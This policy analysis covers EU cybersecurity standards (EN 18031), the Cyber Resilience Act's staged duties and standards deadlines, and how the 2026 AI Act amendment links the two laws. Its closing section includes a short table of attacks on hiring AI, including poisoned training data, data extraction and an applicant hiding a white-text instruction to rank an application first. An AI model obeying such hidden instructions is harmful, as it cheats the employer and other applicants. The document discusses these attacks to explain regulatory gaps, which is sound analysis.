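### A standard with four restrictions

CEN and CENELEC delivered a standard in three parts. EN 18031-1 covers internet-connected devices in general. EN 18031-2 covers devices that process personal data, including toys, childcare products and wearables. EN 18031-3 covers internet-connected devices that handle money or virtual currency. The European Commission found faults in all three parts but cited them, with restrictions, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025).

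| Where there is no presumption of conformity | Parts | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" | All | They explain and give examples but set no specifications, and some refer to national documents |
| Devices that let the user go without a password | All | The device does not deal properly with the risk of unauthorised access |
| Toys and childcare devices without parental or guardian control | EN 18031-2 | Some of the permitted types of access control may not work with parental control |
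| The criteria for assessing secure updates | EN 18031-3 | None of the permitted methods is enough by itself to protect financial assets |

A company might sell a home security camera with an app that asks for a password when the owner first switches the camera on, but also shows a "skip" button. EN 18031's clauses on default passwords allow this, so the camera can comply with the standard in full. But if the owner skips the password, anyone who can reach the camera over the network might be able to watch the video.

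Because of the restriction, the company has no presumption of conformity for this camera, so it has to ask a notified body to judge whether the camera's other protections are good enough. IB-Lenhardt's *EU Cybersecurity Harmonization (With Restrictions)*, a note from a test laboratory, gives manufacturers similar advice. Alternatively, the company can remove the "skip" button and assess the camera itself. That is so much cheaper that manufacturers have probably changed more products because of the restriction than they have sent to notified bodies.

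The restriction on updates is harder to avoid. EN 18031-3 lets a manufacturer protect updates with digital signatures, a secure connection, access controls or some other method. The Commission could have required manufacturers to combine these methods, but it withheld the presumption of conformity from the assessment criteria altogether. A maker of payment devices therefore seems to get no presumption for its updates even if it uses every method in the standard.

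Citing a standard with restrictions is a useful compromise. If the Commission had rejected EN 18031, as it did most construction standards, manufacturers would have had no presumption of conformity for any part of their devices, and the Commission might have had to postpone the rules again.

The Commission can restrict AI standards in the same way, but the developer of a hiring tool will have less reason to change its product than the camera maker had, because it assesses itself whether or not the standard is restricted. Restrictions also work best when the fault is in a clause that the Commission can isolate. If JTC 21 used a poor definition of bias throughout the dataset standard, the Commission might have little left to cite.

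### What the delay may have cost

Between August 2024 and July 2025, manufacturers largely decided for themselves how secure their wireless devices should be. The Commission's memorandum does not estimate how many insecure devices they would sell then or how many attacks might result, so the harm from the extra year is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to test similar devices sold before and after August 2025 and work out how much of any improvement the rules caused.

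The requirements cover every unit that a manufacturer places on the market from August 2025, even if the model is old, so older models get no lasting exemption like the one in the AI Act. But a camera that a family bought during the extra year may stay in use long afterwards, and nobody has to replace it.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act staggers its duties

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from computer games to smart locks. Its duties start in stages, which the European Commission lists on its *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

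| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on approving notified bodies apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2026 | Member states should have enough notified bodies |
| 11 December 2027 | Products must meet the security requirements |

The reporting duty begins when a manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product. Suppose a router maker finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using a flaw to take over its routers. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, a fuller notification with an initial assessment by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix available. For a severe incident, such as an attack that compromises the security of the product, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. These deadlines come from *How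 to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The manufacturer files each report once, on an online platform. The report goes to the responsible national response team, the teams in other countries where the product is available, and ENISA. In exceptional cases, the authorities can delay passing it on because details of an unrepaired flaw could help other attackers.

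The reporting duty does not depend on a harmonised standard. A manufacturer can recognise that criminals are taking over its routers without an agreed test, and legislators could write the deadlines in hours and days. The duty did depend on the reporting platform, which was ready in time, unlike the medical device database EUDAMED. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the platform was live three days after the duty began.

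In June 2026, members of the Commission's expert group asked how the reporting duty applied to older products and to products that manufacturers no longer support, according to the European Commission's *Minutes 5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026). The Commission issued its first guidance on 27 July, less than seven weeks before reporting began. A company unsure whether to report can report anyway, which is much easier than redesigning a product based on a wrong guess about the law.

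### Forty-one requests and one published standard

The European Commission requested standards for the product requirements on 3 February 2025, a little over three months after legislators adopted the law. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) divides the work into general standards for all products and specific ones for products such as browsers, routers and smart cards. The list has 41 entries, but one standard can cover several entries, so the number of standards will be different. The Commission says more than 30 are in preparation.

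| Subject | Entries | Original deadline | Deadline after extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design based on risk | 1 | 30 August 2026 | End of November 2026 |
| Handling vulnerabilities | 1 | 30 August 2026 | End of November 2026 |
| Other general requirements, such as secure default settings | 13 | 30 October 2027 | Unchanged |
| Particular types of product | 26 | 30 October 2026 | End of January 2027 |

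In July, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026) proposed two more months for some of the standards work because of "procedural and technical complexities". On 10 November, the Commission adopted a decision that made the extension three months in total, according to *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an article by the product safety software company IBF Solutions. The changes affected only the standards, and the law's application date was still 11 December 2027.

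When the three standards organisations accepted the request in April 2025, they promised harmonised standards at least a year before the law applied, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Cyber Resilience Act* announcement. They could not have kept that promise for the whole list, because 13 entries were already due only six weeks before the law applies. Because of the extension, the product standards may also miss the promised one-year lead, though only by about seven weeks.

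The first standard came out on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a common framework for managing cybersecurity from a product's design to the end of its life. The main text is EN 40000-1-2, which comes with a separate vocabulary. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission has no plans to cite EN 40000-1-2 in the Official Journal. Manufacturers can use it to organise their work, but following it will not give them a presumption of conformity. Of the general standards, IBF Solutions expects only the one on handling vulnerabilities to provide that presumption.

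The product standards matter more in law, and many are well advanced. In August, ETSI published final drafts of 17 of them, for products such as operating systems, password managers and connected toys. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reported that ETSI expected to finish them by December. Several would require modern cryptography, secure default settings and a list of the software components in each product.

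The committees have so far worked faster than JTC 21, publishing their first standard in 21 months, compared with about three years for the first AI standard. They could build on EN 18031 and on existing standards for industrial control systems, and the Commission's researchers and ENISA had mapped the available standards for them. They also had the final law from the start. Still, EN 40000-1-2 deals with principles and processes, so like EN 18286 it was among the easier texts to agree on.

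The Commission also addressed one of the complaints about JTC 21. Its request requires members of the technical committees to disclose in writing all the interests they represent. The request does not provide for public access to these disclosures, but it shows that the Commission can include a disclosure requirement in a request.

### If the product standards are late

Slides from the European Commission (2025) show who must check each kind of product.

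| Category | Examples | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Mobile apps, computer games | The manufacturer |
| Important | Operating systems, routers, antivirus software | The manufacturer if it applies standards, otherwise an outside assessor |
| Critical | Smart cards, smart meter gateways | An outside assessor |

A late standard therefore matters most to the makers of important products. If ETSI delivers the router standard at the end of January 2027 and the Commission takes 108 days to cite it (the 2021 median for all sectors), router makers will have it by mid-May, with almost seven months left to use it. If the Commission sends the text back for a serious revision, the delay could take up most of that time.

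Router makers could then be worse off than before. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) explains that the Commission will repeal the older cybersecurity rules for radio equipment on 11 December 2027 because the Cyber Resilience Act covers everything in them. According to a Council of the European Union document, the Commission plans to delete the references to EN 18031 afterwards. A company that could assess its own router under EN 18031 on 10 December would need a notified body for the same router a day later if there were no cited standard under the new law. Makers of infusion pumps had a similar experience when the medical device rules changed in 2021.

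By June 2026 the Commission was preparing for this by advising national authorities on how to accredit notified bodies where standards were missing, and ENISA had published a document on the technical skills these bodies need. Members of the expert group expected competition for assessments, partly because some makers of default products may want an outside check even though the rules do not require one. If there are too few assessors in 2027, the EU could face pressure for a delay, as it did over medical devices.

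Makers of default products can assess themselves whether or not standards are ready, but they are unlikely to get a presumption of conformity for most of the requirements. The Commission is preparing a second request for standards to fill this gap. If it takes nearly as long as the first, few of those standards will be ready by December 2027.

### A shortcut for high-risk AI systems

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act links the two laws. Under the new Article 42(3), quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a high-risk AI system "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. There are three conditions:

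- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements.
- The manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet that law's requirements.
- The manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this shortcut. Article 42(3) repeats it in the AI Act, where AI companies are more likely to find it. The shortcut covers only cybersecurity, so a provider must still meet the requirements on accuracy and robustness separately. Some providers cannot use it, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices or, in general, services that people use only through a website, which probably include many hiring tools.

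For the systems it does cover, the shortcut avoids duplicate work on subjects such as encryption, access control and updates. It is less clear how the standards will deal with attacks that work only against AI. Article 15 requires protection, where appropriate, against attackers who manipulate training data or design inputs to mislead a model. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals also mention such attacks, but none of the 41 entries in the request for standards does. The request only asks the standards bodies to take high-risk AI systems into account where appropriate.

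Consider hiring software that an employer installs on its own computers:

| Attack | Example | Why ordinary security may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Someone plants false career histories in a public dataset before the developer downloads it | The attacker never touches the finished product |
| Misleading input | An applicant hides an instruction in white text telling the software to rank the application first | Applicants are allowed to submit documents |
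| Extracting training data | A user sends thousands of queries to recover details of people whose data trained the model | Each query looks like normal use |

The third condition formally closes this gap, because a manufacturer that ignored these attacks could not demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires. But the manufacturer still needs to know how much protection is enough, and JTC 21's cybersecurity standard, which is meant to define that, is still an unfinished draft. The shortcut therefore avoids the late AI standard for ordinary security but still depends on it for attacks specific to AI. Until JTC 21 finishes, a manufacturer of a default product will usually have to judge for itself how much protection against these attacks is enough.

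An authority could still challenge a declaration that does not address poisoned data or misleading inputs. But companies and inspectors may treat compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act as sufficient and give little attention to the third condition. The Commission could reduce that risk in its guidance on how the two laws fit together. It began work on the guidance in November 2025 and, as of June 2026, aimed to adopt it by the end of the year.

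### Starting with duties that need no standard

The reporting duty probably reduces the harm from waiting for the product requirements. In the 15 months before those requirements apply, authorities will learn within a day about flaws that manufacturers know attackers are using. They can warn users and other countries, and the manufacturer has to explain itself while it works on a fix. The duty also covers products already in people's homes, which the later requirements mostly will not.

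But a report comes only after an attack has begun. A company can still sell a camera with no password in early 2027 if it falls outside the radio equipment rules, for instance because it connects only by cable. Manufacturers also have to report only what they know about. A company that never monitors its products may not find out that criminals are exploiting them, so the least careful firms could send the fewest reports. When ENISA surveyed small and medium-sized firms in early 2026, their weakest area was responding to incidents and looking after products once they were on sale. The reporting duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to judge how well firms are complying.

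Legislators can also start with a few simple product rules. Since April 2024, the United Kingdom has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. An inspector can check all three without a long technical standard. The EU could have introduced similar rules while CEN and CENELEC worked on EN 18031. However, it would have needed a new legal basis, and the rules would have addressed only the most basic weaknesses.

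Providers can meet some duties in the AI Act without technical standards. For example, a provider does not need an accuracy standard to register a high-risk system in a public database or to report a death the system has caused. Legislators could have made these duties apply clearly from August 2026 and postponed only the technical requirements, but they also postponed the definition of a high-risk system, which these duties depend on.

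Early reporting would have worked better for some AI systems than for others. An operator will notice if AI that controls a power grid causes a blackout, but the developer of a hiring tool that rejects qualified women for a year may never find out unless it tests for bias. Registration would have been more useful for hiring tools, because equality bodies and researchers could at least have seen which tools were on sale and asked how their developers had tested them.
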